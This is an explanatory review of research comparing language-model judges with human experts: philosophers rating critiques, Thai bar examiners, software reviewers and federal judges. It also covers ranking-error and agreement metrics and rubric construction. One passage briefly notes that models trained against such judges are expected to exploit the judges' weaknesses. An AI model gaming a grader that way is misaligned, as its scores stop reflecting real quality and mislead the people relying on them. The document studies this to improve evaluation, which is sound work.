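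The experts are right. Premise 1 reports what somebody believes, and a person who thinks Bertie should stay single can accept it. A report that Aunt Dahlia believes a train leaves at noon can be true even if the train leaves at one. Similarly, premise 1 contains the word "ought" but doesn't imply that anybody ought to do anything. Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning that the premise describes a belief, but still concluded that it "smuggles in normative content".

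Another critique is that the flaw lies in premise 2, which implies a moral claim. If everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, then whenever she believes that people ought to do something, they ought to do it. The same three experts rated this critique between 0.95 and 1.00. It is much better than the first, though its near-perfect rating is more open to dispute than the first one's zero. A defender of the argument could reply that premise 2 tells nobody what to do, because Aunt Dahlia might have no moral beliefs at all. The critic could answer that establishing premise 2 requires checking any moral beliefs she does have, which takes moral judgment.

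Cooper and colleagues describe Opus 4's mistake as fairly typical of models at the time, which reached wrong answers without much thought. Including rated examples in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these failures. The mistake is surprising on Hollis and Lukes's view, because distinguishing a belief from a report of it is one of the most basic parts of reasoning. It fits Winch's view better, because Opus 4 seems to have recognized a standard objection and applied it to a premise it didn't fit. Hidden moral premises are a familiar fault in arguments of this kind, and Opus 4 called this one a "well-known fallacy".

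### Measuring how well a model ranks critiques

One measure of a model's performance, the weighted pairwise ranking error, compares critiques of the same position two at a time. If the model puts a pair in the same order as the expert, its loss is 0. If it reverses them, its loss is the gap between the expert's two ratings, and if it rates them equally, its loss is half that gap. Suppose a position has three critiques:

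| Critique | Expert's overall rating | Model's overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The model correctly puts A above B and above C, but it wrongly puts C above B, where the expert's gap is 0.4. Its error for this position is

(0 + 0 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.13

A judge that guessed at random would lose half of each gap on average, for an expected error of (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.33. The final figure is the average over all positions. Weighting by the gap makes sense because an expert who rates two critiques 0.45 and 0.43 has little confidence in their order. However, the measure ignores the absolute level of the ratings, so a model that rated the three critiques 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would have no error, even though it gave a worthless critique 0.7.

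Random guessing had an error of 0.173 on the 2025 dataset, lower than in the example because many positions had no good critiques and the gaps were small. GPT-5 had the lowest error, at 0.080, and Opus 4 had an error of 0.099. A few small models did no better than guessing. Newer and larger models from the same company generally ranked the critiques better, but letting a model reason at length before it answered made little difference. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on math and coding, and that the training doesn't carry over.

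The prompt for this test included the rubric's guidance on overall ratings but not its detailed rules, such as the one about appeals to authority. Some of the errors may therefore be due to missing information about the experts' conventions.

### How closely the experts agreed

To compare complete sets of ratings, Cooper and colleagues used a weighted distance:

distance = 0.5 × gap in overall rating
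+ 0.2 × gap in (centrality × strength)
+ 0.1 × gap in clarity + 0.1 × gap in correctness
+ 0.05 × gap in dead weight + 0.05 × gap in single issue

If the main rater found a critique very unclear, only the clarity and overall ratings count, in equal parts. Three experts had each rated more than 100 of the same critiques as Cooper without seeing her ratings. All three were closer to her first ratings than GPT-5 was on the same critiques:

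| Expert | Critiques in common | Expert's distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

Two raters would have a distance of 0.14 if they differed by 0.2 on each of two measures, the overall rating and centrality times strength, and matched on everything else.

In a separate test, four experts rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then discussed their disagreements in writing and in two meetings that took seven or eight hours in total. Before the discussion, each expert's ratings were on average between 0.081 and 0.127 from the group's final average. Afterwards, they were between 0.058 and 0.069 from it, while GPT-5's were 0.169 from it. The comparison slightly favors the experts, because the average includes each expert's final ratings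 but not GPT-5's. With four raters, a person's distance from the group average is only three quarters of their distance from the average of the other three. After correcting for this, the experts would still be much closer to the average than GPT-5.

Large disagreements arose most often because raters interpreted the position or the critique differently, or disagreed about how much detail a refutation needs. Davidson would have expected the differences in interpretation, since nobody can judge a text before deciding what it means. By the end, the experts had narrowed nearly all the large disagreements to within 0.3. In one case, they largely agreed on how strong a critique was while holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was true. The researchers had hoped for this result, but it is only one case.

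Three disagreements stayed large. One concerned the view that only interference by others can make people less free, so poverty doesn't. According to the critique, someone born without legs and someone whose government had their legs removed at birth are equally unable to walk, and so equally unfree to do so. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, while the other three experts gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. They disagreed about how compelling the comparison was, and the rubric offers little help with that beyond instructing raters to combine their own intuition with a guess about what most people would find intuitive.

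Another was about a proposal to make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, by moving households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Oesterheld rated it 0.13 and Kastner 0.70, because the group couldn't agree on whether anyone making such a proposal must already have considered that right. Judging what a position's proponents have already considered takes knowledge of the surrounding debate, which the text of the position often doesn't provide.

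The experts also reached similar overall ratings from different ratings for strength and centrality. One position praised approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, for sparing voters from thinking strategically. The critique was that a voter who likes A and B almost equally still has to guess whether C might win before deciding whether to vote for B as well as A. Four experts gave this critique similar overall ratings, from 0.27 to 0.35, but their ratings ranged from 0.55 to 0.94 for strength and from 0.33 to 0.50 for centrality. Cooper and colleagues found that raters could often describe the same critique either as a strong attack on a minor point or as a weak attack on a major one. They don't try to resolve these differences and use only the product of strength and centrality. This is sensible for scoring, but readers can't tell from a model's score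 whether the model divides credit between the two as any of the experts would.

### The agreement ceiling and newer scores

The LMCA score in use in 2026 is simpler than the earlier measures. Epoch AI, a research organization, describes it as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues don't expect even an ideal judge to score 100, because the experts' ratings contain errors. They estimate the agreement ceiling, the highest score a model could be expected to reach, at about 85.

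A simplified calculation shows how agreement between experts can imply a ceiling. Assume that each of two experts gives the ideal rating plus some error of their own, that the errors are equally large, and that they are unrelated. If the two experts' ratings correlate at 0.72, each expert's ratings correlate with the ideal ones at

√0.72 ≈ 0.85

A model that always gave the ideal rating would then also have a correlation of 0.85 with either expert. But if the experts share some mistakes, they will agree more closely than their accuracy justifies, and the calculated ceiling will be too high. The ceiling also applies only to a judge that gives the ideal ratings, so a model could in principle exceed it by learning the experts' shared mistakes.

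Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, developed the Conceptual Reasoning Index with Anthropic. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, and two other tests make up 20% each. On August 10, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of 91. Even with perfect scores on the other two tests, Opus 5 would have needed at least 56 on LMCA to reach 73.6. Cooper and colleagues reported that the best models were still well below 85 on LMCA. They loosely estimated that scores would begin to level off near the ceiling about a year later.

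ACCoRD, one of the other two tests, checks whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The index uses 567 such checks that the researchers approved by hand. A model that fails them is reasoning badly by almost anybody's standard. Passing them is weak evidence of a shared standard, though, because a model that considered every objection worthless could still be consistent.

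DTBench tests reasoning about cases in which a person's choice is evidence about what similar agents will do or have predicted. The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that you would not take the smaller sum in an open box. Philosophers disagree about whether to take both boxes. Epoch AI explains that 130 of the benchmark's questions ask about attitudes on matters like this and are not scored. The other 407 have objectively correct answers, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right, compared with the 40% expected from guessing. People and models can evidently agree almost completely on some philosophical questions once the disputed ones are removed. LMCA can't separate disputed from undisputed questions as cleanly, because the strength of an objection may depend on the disputed question.

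### Training a judge on the experts' ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tests whether a model can learn to judge more like the experts, a question *Comparing models with experts* leaves open. The researchers used Qwen 3.6-27B, a model small enough to train cheaply, and had it rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9 without writing its reasoning. They averaged the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, so equal chances of 6 and 8 would give a rating of 7. During training, they rewarded the model for putting most of its probability on digits near the expert's rating.

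They repeated the training with five different divisions of the data, and each time the trained model did better than the original on critiques it hadn't trained on. A few hundred ratings were enough to close about half of the gap between the original Qwen model and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge. The researchers infer that the model already had much of the necessary ability and that training mostly brought it out.

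Most of the gain came from recognizing bad critiques. In one division of the data, the test set included 100 critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower:

| Author of the bad critique | Number | Original model's average rating | Original model rated 0.9 or more | Trained model rated 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| A person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The original model may have overrated bad model-written critiques because of their fluent, confident prose, but the way the researchers built the dataset may also explain it. They used model judges to choose many of the model-written critiques, looking for ones on which the judges disagreed and including some that the judges had wrongly rated highly. The bad critiques by models were therefore partly a selection of ones that model judges tend to overrate. The researchers acknowledge this selection but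 consider it fairly weak, since nobody chose critiques to fool this particular Qwen model. The sample is also small, with about 17 critiques by models and 4 by people.

Style could also have helped the trained model. Most model-written critiques in LMCA are weak, while the long ones written by the researchers are nearly always strong. A judge that knew nothing about philosophy could therefore do well by guessing who wrote each critique. To test this, the researchers had both models rate reworded versions. The trained model kept its advantage over the original model, and both gave almost the same ratings to a critique before and after rewording, so neither relied much on exact wording.

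The Mandarin results were less clear. When the researchers translated the critiques, the trained model did worse than the original in two of the five divisions. They suspected that they had stopped training too early, so for one division they went through the training data twelve times instead of three:

| Ranking error in one division of the data | Original model | Three passes | Twelve passes |
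|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

After twelve passes, the model ranked critiques about equally well in both languages, so it can't have relied on English phrasing. It could still have relied on cues that survive translation, such as length, a confident tone, or several general worries that are never developed.

Changing the substance of a critique while keeping its style would test more directly what the model's ratings depend on. The two Aunt Dahlia critiques come close to this, since they open in the same way but object to different premises. But the better one is also much longer, so a judge that rewarded length would rank them correctly too. Someone could write an equally long and confident critique that objects to premise 1. If the trained model still rated that critique near 0, the model would probably be responding to the mistake.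 The model doesn't give reasons for its ratings, so this kind of experiment is one of the few ways to learn what they depend on.

The researchers hope to use such judges to train other models to write better philosophical arguments. They expect those models to exploit the judges' weaknesses. A cue that is harmless in a fixed set of critiques could do a lot of harm once a model is rewarded for producing it.

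### Whose standard the models match

A high LMCA score mostly means that a model rates critiques as Cooper does. The other experts' ratings show that her standard isn't purely personal, but they are a small group who worked on the rubric together and share an interest in this kind of philosophy. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. For instance, they found that disagreements about controversial conclusions were a much smaller problem than differences of interpretation. A group that included committed religious believers, or philosophers who distrust thought experiments, might have found the reverse.

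Experts don't always agree this well about arguments. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates each judged the same 180 pairs of legal arguments, choosing the argument in each pair that they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, or 56%, when chance would have produced about 50%. Persuasiveness is harder to define than refutation, and the two arguments in a pair may often have been about equally good. Still, the result suggests that much of the agreement in LMCA is due to its rubric, its raters or both.

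Two models can also match human ratings equally well but judge arguments differently. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) had 12 models compare arguments on their logic, their rhetoric and their contribution to a debate. Some models agreed only weakly with Llama-70B, one of the larger models, yet matched human judgments about as well as it did, so they must have matched the human judges on partly different cases. Two models that both score 70 on LMCA could likewise make quite different mistakes.

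This matters when people treat the score as a measure of reasoning in general. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) trained models to avoid large gambles and used LMCA as one check for side effects. If a model's score fell after such training, the score alone couldn't show whether the model's reasoning had become worse or had moved away from Cooper's standard toward another defensible one.

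The experts' long discussions raise a further doubt, because discussion can create agreement as well as reveal it. If one expert points out a reading that another has missed, the second can apply their existing standard and arrive at the same rating. But two experts who give different amounts of credit to vague critiques may settle on a number between their own. Cooper and colleagues told the raters to change a rating only because of considerations about the argument, and never just because others disagreed, but people can't always tell which of these moved them.

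Some of the agreement didn't depend on discussion. Cooper rechecked most of her ratings for the 52 critiques before she saw anyone else's. This reduced her distance from the group's eventual average from 0.123 to 0.077, most of the way to where the experts ended up. She could see the best models' judgments while rechecking, but she thought they helped little compared with looking again. The improvement is probably somewhat exaggerated, because she had made some of her first ratings under earlier versions of the rubric and her final ratings are part of the average.

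The experts could test what their meetings added by separately rating a new set of critiques. If they agreed more closely than they had at first on the 52, the discussion would have given them a standard they could apply to new critiques. Otherwise, they would only have settled how to rate those 52.

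## Bar examiners and models marking the same essays

The philosophers who rated critiques for LMCA worked on their rubric together and spent hours discussing their disagreements. Many examiners instead work alone from a rubric someone else wrote. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three Thai bar examiners and 26 language models mark the same 15 exam answers. Every marker had the question, the official marking rules, a reference answer and the candidate's answer. They didn't see one another's marks, and the examiners hadn't compared their marking beforehand.

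### The exam and its marking rules

The researchers ran a mock exam with three questions on partnership and company law. The examiners wrote the questions and reference answers for this exam, so the models couldn't have seen them in training. The candidates were 42 law students and practitioners and eight language models. The researchers copied the models' answers into ordinary answer booklets without telling the examiners. The models averaged 13.1 out of 30 and the people averaged 12.0, both below the usual pass mark of 15. The 15 answers that everybody marked came from five of these candidates, including Claude 4.6 Opus.

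Under the Thai Bar Council's rules, the mark depends on whether the final answer is right and on how good the reasoning is:

| Reasoning | Final answer wrong | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable | 0 | 0–1 |
| Somewhat acceptable | 1–2 | 2–5 |
| Acceptable | – | 5–6 |
| Good | 2–4 | 7–8 |
| Very good | – | 9–10 |

The rules don't define "acceptable" or "good", so examiners rely on their training and experience to tell them apart. The reference answer usually helps, because it names the sections of the Civil and Commercial Code that decide the case.

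### A right answer that leaves out the deciding section

In the second question, a company's shareholders replace its directors. The company registers the change, but before the government publishes it in the Royal Gazette, two of the old directors buy 20 refrigerators in the company's name and keep them for themselves. Candidates had to say whether the seller could make the company pay. According to the reference answer, the seller could, because Section 1023/1 stops a company from using its directors' lack of authority against someone who dealt with them in good faith.

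One candidate also concluded that the company had to pay. The candidate reasoned that outsiders couldn't be expected to know about an unpublished change and that buying refrigerators was part of the company's business, so the law protected the seller. The answer never mentions Section 1023/1. Examiner A gave it 1 out of 10, B gave it 7 and C gave it 8. They split in the same way over two other answers to this question:

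| Answer | A | B | C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one described above | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second disputed answer | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third disputed answer | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

A thought a candidate who hasn't stated the rule that decides the case has given no usable legal reasoning, so a right conclusion earns at most 1. B and C thought the candidate had given good reasons for protecting the seller and had only left out the section that does so. The marking rules don't settle which view is right.

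Akarajaradwong and colleagues consider both readings legitimate, but B and C's reading is easier to defend for this answer. Half the marks were for a second part of the question, about a contract the new directors signed. Section 1023/1 doesn't affect that part, and the candidate reached the right conclusion on it. Under the rules, examiners must mark each issue separately, so a candidate who earned nothing on the first part could still have scored well above 1. B had also written the reference answer, and presumably knew how much the missing section was supposed to matter.

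The researchers think the markers noticed the same facts and disagreed only about how to classify them. This fits the first answer, where A's comment and all three models' comments mention the missing section. It fits the second answer less well, because at least some of the disagreement there seems to have been about what the candidate had written. A complained that the candidate hadn't dealt with the gap between registration and publication, but GPT-5.4 Pro credited the candidate with discussing it.

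### Where the models landed

On the ten answers to the other two questions, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 both among the three examiners and among Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that all 29 markers agree when the rules settle how to judge both the final answer and the reasoning. But these figures cover only six markers, and the others varied more. On the 12 undisputed answers, the examiners' average marks were between 5.5 and 6.25, while one model averaged 4.7 and another 7.4. Across all 15 answers, GPT-5.4 Mini's marks were negatively correlated with B's.

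On the three disputed answers, 22 of the 26 models averaged 5 or more, which the researchers count as in or near B and C's range of 6 to 8. Sixteen of them averaged within that range. Three more models averaged between 4.5 and 4.9. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to A. It gave two of the answers 1 and 0.5, for reasons like A's, but gave the third 5.5. Across all 15 answers, its marks correlated at only 0.22 with A's, so no model consistently marked as A did.

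Many of the 22 models didn't exactly share B and C's reading either. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro all rated the first candidate's reasoning "acceptable", a category that none of the examiners' marks fell into. They marked the candidate down one category for the missing section, which is closer to B and C's view than to A's.

Large and small models from many companies leaned the same way, and how well a model did on the exam made no obvious difference. Claude 4.6 Opus scored 20 out of 30 on the exam and gave the disputed answers an average mark of 6.0. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 8 out of 30 and gave the same answers an average of 6.5.

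Examiner B gave an answer about a partnership 4 out of 10, judging the reasoning good but the conclusion wrong. Claude and Gemini also gave it 4, but they rated the conclusion correct and the reasoning only somewhat acceptable.

The finding about the minority reading depends on three answers and one examiner. If Thai examiners in general were evenly divided over missing sections, a random group of three would still split two to one 75% of the time, so the reading B and C shared may not be the majority view in the profession.

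### How choosing a judge removes the minority reading

Developers often choose a model judge by testing several and keeping the one that agrees most closely with a group of people. The examiners' average mark for the first disputed answer was 5.33. A model that marked like A would be 4.33 away from this average, one that marked like B would be 1.67 away, and one that gave 5.5 would be 0.17 away. Choosing by distance from the average would eliminate the model that shared A's reading and favor a mark that no examiner gave. If the developers used the middle mark of 7 instead, the model that marked like A would be even further away.

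This explains how a minority reading can disappear when developers choose a judge. It doesn't explain why nearly all of the 26 models already agreed more with B and C, since nobody had picked them for that. One possible cause is that people who rate models' answers during training tend to give partial credit, but the study didn't test this.

Losing the minority reading isn't obviously bad for candidates. Somebody who forgot to mention Section 1023/1 could get 1 or 8 from these examiners, depending on who marked the paper, whereas most of the models would give a mark near 6. But if the Bar Council later decided that A was right, nearly all the models would be wrong in the same direction, and their agreement would make the error hard to notice. Akarajaradwong and colleagues recommend looking for gaps in the rules before choosing a judge, then comparing each model with every legitimate reading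 separately.

### Scoring legal reasoning about human rights

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, a small study, also found that models agreed with one another more than people did. Three senior law students and three models scored GPT-5.4's assessments of freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights against the Court's own reasoning. For comprehensiveness, alpha was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the students. The models' scores matched the students' average only weakly.

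These figures exaggerate the difference. The students' scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time on a five-point scale. Most of their scores were 4 or 5, which keeps alpha low even when raters nearly agree. The small spread also makes it harder for any judge's scores to correlate strongly with theirs. The models agreed with each other no more than the students did on conciseness, with an alpha of 0.08 compared with the students' 0.11. Both groups ranked the three prompts used to produce the assessments in the same order.

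The study also shows what written instructions can leave out. One prompt set out the Court's four-step test: whether there was an interference with free expression, whether it was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. With this prompt, GPT-5.4 almost never skipped a step. But in a case about printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner in Turkey, its assessment of the last step scored only 2 out of 5. The Court had accepted the restriction because staff couldn't reasonably check large numbers of loose pages for hidden messages. The researchers suggest that the Court relied on tacit knowledge of what makes a prison workable, which the model missed. The model also lacked the parties' arguments, which the Court had heard, so missing information may be part of the explanation.

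### Checking criticisms of software proposals

People and models agreed much better in *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can find and fix faults in proposed changes to large open-source programs. Two human reviewers checked 28 responses against written criteria and agreed on 89.6% of 852 decisions, with a kappa of 0.75. On average, a single model judgment matched a human reviewer's on 89.9% of those decisions, with a kappa of 0.74.

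These reviewers had an easier task than the bar examiners. For example, a proposal for Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers, was meant to help programs whose parts all have to run at once. But if two such programs each needed four processors and only four were available, each could still take two and hold on to them while waiting for the rest. Kubernetes maintainers pointed this out in a public review. A grader who has that criticism in writing only needs to check whether a response makes it too, and doesn't have to discover the fault or decide how serious it is.

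The maintainers also objected to letting each program set its own waiting time, because Kubernetes leaves decisions about sharing resources to administrators. A newcomer who read only the proposal probably wouldn't think of this objection. The criterion is internal to Kubernetes design, but once the maintainers have stated the objection, outsiders can check whether a response includes it.

Finding the faults was much harder for models than checking for them. The best of 23 agents scored 0.447 out of 1, and 35.6% of the criteria were not met by any agent. Agents got no credit for faults that the maintainers hadn't raised, so some of their other criticisms may have been good. Still, the results suggest that a model can reliably apply the maintainers' criteria even if it can't come up with many of them.

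This kind of reliability takes a lot of expert work because the criteria for one proposal are of little use for the next. The Thai marking rules cover any question in the exam but leave examiners to decide how good the reasoning is. The software criteria leave graders much less to decide because maintainers have already reviewed that proposal.

### How averaging flatters a model judge

Researchers who compare a model with several people often combine the people's ratings into a single pooled label. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make a model look better than a person. In one of the paper's datasets, six people rated how well programmers' notes explained the reason for a code change. On the 200 notes the raters disagreed about most, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label, measured by alpha, was 0.63, while the people's agreement with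 one another was 0.40.

But GPT-4 had the easier comparison, because a pooled label is less erratic than any one person's ratings. Suppose each rating combines a quality that all the raters respond to with a personal quirk, and that the two vary equally. Any two people's ratings will then correlate at 0.50. One person's ratings will correlate with the average of five others at

1 / √(2 × 1.2) ≈ 0.65

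because the five people's quirks partly cancel out. When He and colleagues compared each person with the pooled label of the other five, alpha rose from 0.40 to 0.57. This removed most of GPT-4's apparent lead, and the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-4 did keep a small lead when they compared it with individual raters instead.

Selecting only items that people disagree about also gives a model a false advantage, because those people are then certain to agree poorly with each other. On summaries of computer code where three people had all given different ratings, GPT-4 Turbo seemed to agree with the people far better than they agreed with each other. When He and colleagues put one of the people in the model's place and used only the other two to select the disputed summaries, that person also seemed to agree with the other two better than they agreed with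 each other, and by a wider margin than GPT-4 Turbo did on the same summaries. Over whole datasets, the best model judges scored below the human baseline in all nine comparisons.

Both effects are relevant to the Thai results. A model that gives 5.5 to an answer the examiners marked 1, 7 and 8 will do well against the pooled label, although it agrees closely with none of them. The three disputed answers also account for most of the difference in consistency between examiners and models. Alpha on all 15 answers was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among the three main models, but without those three answers it was 0.73 and 0.79. Selection alone probably doesn't explain the examiners' split, though, because examiner A was the strictest all three times.

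### Finding criteria by grading

The Thai examiners started with a complete set of official rules, but people who write their own rubrics often don't know what they want until they have graded some work. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this criteria drift. They watched nine software practitioners use a tool for building automatic graders. Most worked on a prompt asking a model to list the people, companies and other named things in 100 tweets. They needed criteria to grade the lists, but changed those criteria as they graded.

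Some participants added criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, and reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants started by failing any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more lists, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another noticed that some lists kept the hashtag in "#Nike" while others just had "Nike", and had to decide whether either was acceptable, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

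Even when people graded some outputs before writing any criteria, they refined their criteria as they graded more. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to be consistent with earlier grades. This makes the grades look more reliable but hides that the grader has changed their mind.

The participant with the hashtags may have been working out what they had wanted all along, while the participants who went from "all" to "most" may have lowered their standard to suit what the model could do. The grades alone don't show which kind of criteria drift occurred, and a developer who used the later grades to test the model would be judging it partly by a standard that its own outputs had shaped. If criteria are open-ended, as Winch held, we should expect some drift in any practice. But lawyers and examiners have colleagues who can object when somebody relaxes a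 criterion for a bad reason, and these participants were grading alone.

### Building rubrics from cases

Some researchers now write rubrics by comparing pieces of work. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to add a column of totals to one sheet of a workbook and leave the other sheets unchanged. An obvious rubric would check that the column exists, the totals are right and the other sheets are unchanged. Suppose one attempt uses formulas and another pastes in the correct numbers. Both pass, but only the formulas will update when the data changes. A third attempt changes the style of a heading on another sheet, and graders may disagree about whether that breaks the rule. Reading the attempts side by side makes both problems easier to notice.

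In RubricCraft, models write a rubric, grade attempts with it, look for differences between attempts that it misses, and revise it. On a set of spreadsheet tasks, a model grader passed 29.5% of wrong outputs with these rubrics and 42.6% with rubrics that a model had written from the task and the original workbook. Comparing attempts can't explain all of the improvement, because most of RubricCraft's first drafts needed no revision, and its models also had more detailed instructions and access to the differences between the correct workbook and the original.

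Hasanbeig and colleagues tested the comparison more directly by repairing rubrics with attempts from three families of models. Model reviewers examined 19 of the repairs and judged that 11 improved the rubric and 4 made it worse. Some of the bad repairs made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made. A rubric built from models' work can therefore make their shared habits into grading criteria, much as choosing a judge by agreement can favor a shared reading.

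Experts' finished work is another source of cases. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a model read published papers and write criteria for judging other plans to reach the same research goal. Some of the criteria cover requirements that the goal doesn't state. Machine learning experts approved 84% of the criteria they checked. However, the model may mistake a paper's particular approach for a requirement. For example, one criterion for plans to improve instructions for software tools requires a trial-and-error method, although a good plan might work another way.

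### Whether a rubric can carry a standard to an outsider

The Thai marking rules didn't give even experienced markers a fully shared standard. A, B and C had the same rules, similar training and experience of marking the exam, but they still disagreed about what a missing section was worth. The models' results suggest that the reference answers did more than the rules to help markers agree. Alpha among the three main models fell from 0.77 to 0.57 when Akarajaradwong and colleagues withheld the rules, and to 0.47 when they withheld the reference answers instead. This fits Corsi and colleagues' finding that full marking criteria didn't help models match university lecturers.

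People also learn standards from marked examples, so expecting a model to learn one from a rubric alone would be unfair. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026), four legal experts developed guidelines for judging whether passages from a human rights case support the finding that a state violated someone's rights. They labeled three decisions separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the guidelines, then repeated this with nine more decisions in three rounds. They had to define "supports" more precisely, among other things. If experts in human rights law needed 12 cases to settle this, an outsider is unlikely to understand it as well just by reading the guidelines.

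Marked examples don't always help models. Namazov and colleagues asked three older open models whether sets of passages were enough to establish a violation, and compared their answers with an expert's. When they added the expert's judgments on other cases to the prompt, kappa rose from −0.03 to 0.20 for one model but fell from 0.40 to 0.30 for another. With only 30 sets of passages, either change could be due to chance. Larger numbers of examples can work better. The small Qwen model trained on a few hundred ratings of philosophical critiques closed about half the gap between it and a much stronger judge.

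The choice of examples also matters. If every good answer in the set names the deciding section and every bad answer reaches the wrong conclusion, the marks fit A's reading and B's equally well. A trainee examiner would have the same problem, but could ask a senior examiner how to mark an answer that reaches the right conclusion without naming the section. A model can learn this only if someone adds such answers to the set or explains how to mark them.

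Akarajaradwong and colleagues haven't yet tested whether models can learn A's reading from examples. Someone could show a model several answers that A marked down for missing sections, then ask it to mark new answers in other areas of law. If its marks matched A's, the models in the study could probably have applied the strict reading but weren't given a reason to. If it marked answers down for every missing section, including ones that A considered unimportant, it would have learned a simpler rule than A's.

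## Federal judges and GPT models deciding the same cases

Judges sometimes have to decide whether to apply a rule that would produce an unjust result, whereas exam markers check whether a candidate has applied the law correctly. Formalists think judges should follow the rule even when the result is unjust. Legal realists think judges often don't, because fairness, policy and sympathy influence them whatever reasons they give in their written opinions. Researchers gave language models cases that American federal judges had already decided in experiments, and most of the models followed the law more closely than the judges did. Either the judges made mistakes, or they departed from the rules by a criterion that the models didn't apply.

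### A war-crimes appeal in four versions

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 federal judges an appeal adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military leader of aiding war crimes by supporting the forces that committed them. The appeal depended on whether prosecutors had to prove that he specifically directed his help toward the crimes. The judges had an hour to read the materials and uphold or reverse the conviction.

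Some judges received an earlier decision ruling that prosecutors didn't have to prove this, which favored upholding the conviction. The others received a decision ruling that prosecutors did have to prove it, which favored reversal. The judges could disagree with the earlier decision, but courts usually give such precedents some weight. The defendant also varied between Horvat, who deeply regretted the war's violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, and Vuković, who publicly ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Neither man's later attitude had any obvious bearing on the legal question.

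The law professor Eric Posner and his co-author Shivam Saran repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o and first released their results in January 2025. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, ran each of the four versions 25 times. They compared the model's decisions with those of the judges and of 91 law students, whom Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, had given the same appeal. The differences they report imply these rates of upholding the conviction:

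| Precedent favors | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversing | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

A precedent favoring reversal lowered GPT-4o's rate of upholding convictions by 22 percentage points, while the choice of defendant changed it by only 6 points, which could be due to chance. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but they upheld Vuković's conviction 93% of the time and Horvat's 56%.

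The largest gap between GPT-4o and the judges came when the precedent counted against the sympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran measure it with Cohen's h, which gives extra weight to differences near 0% or 100%:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

For rates of 1.00 and 0.40, h is 3.14 − 1.37 = 1.77, which is above the 0.8 that researchers conventionally call large. In the same version, h between GPT-4o and the students was 0.61. No difference between GPT-4o and the students was statistically significant.

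The evidence that sympathy moved the judges is weaker than the averages suggest. It comes almost entirely from the first row of the table, and the reported figures imply that only ten judges decided that version of the case. If sympathy generally made judges lenient, they should have been at least as lenient when the precedent also favored Horvat, but in that version they upheld his conviction 83% of the time. Posner and Saran think the small sample may explain this.

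No written decision in any group mentioned sympathy, so if it did influence the judges, their stated reasons were incomplete. GPT-4o and the students mostly reached similar verdicts but differed in the grounds they gave. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99% of its decisions, compared with 63% for the students and 61% for the judges. The students discussed policy in 63% of their decisions, while GPT-4o never did.

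### Prompting GPT-4o to decide like a judge

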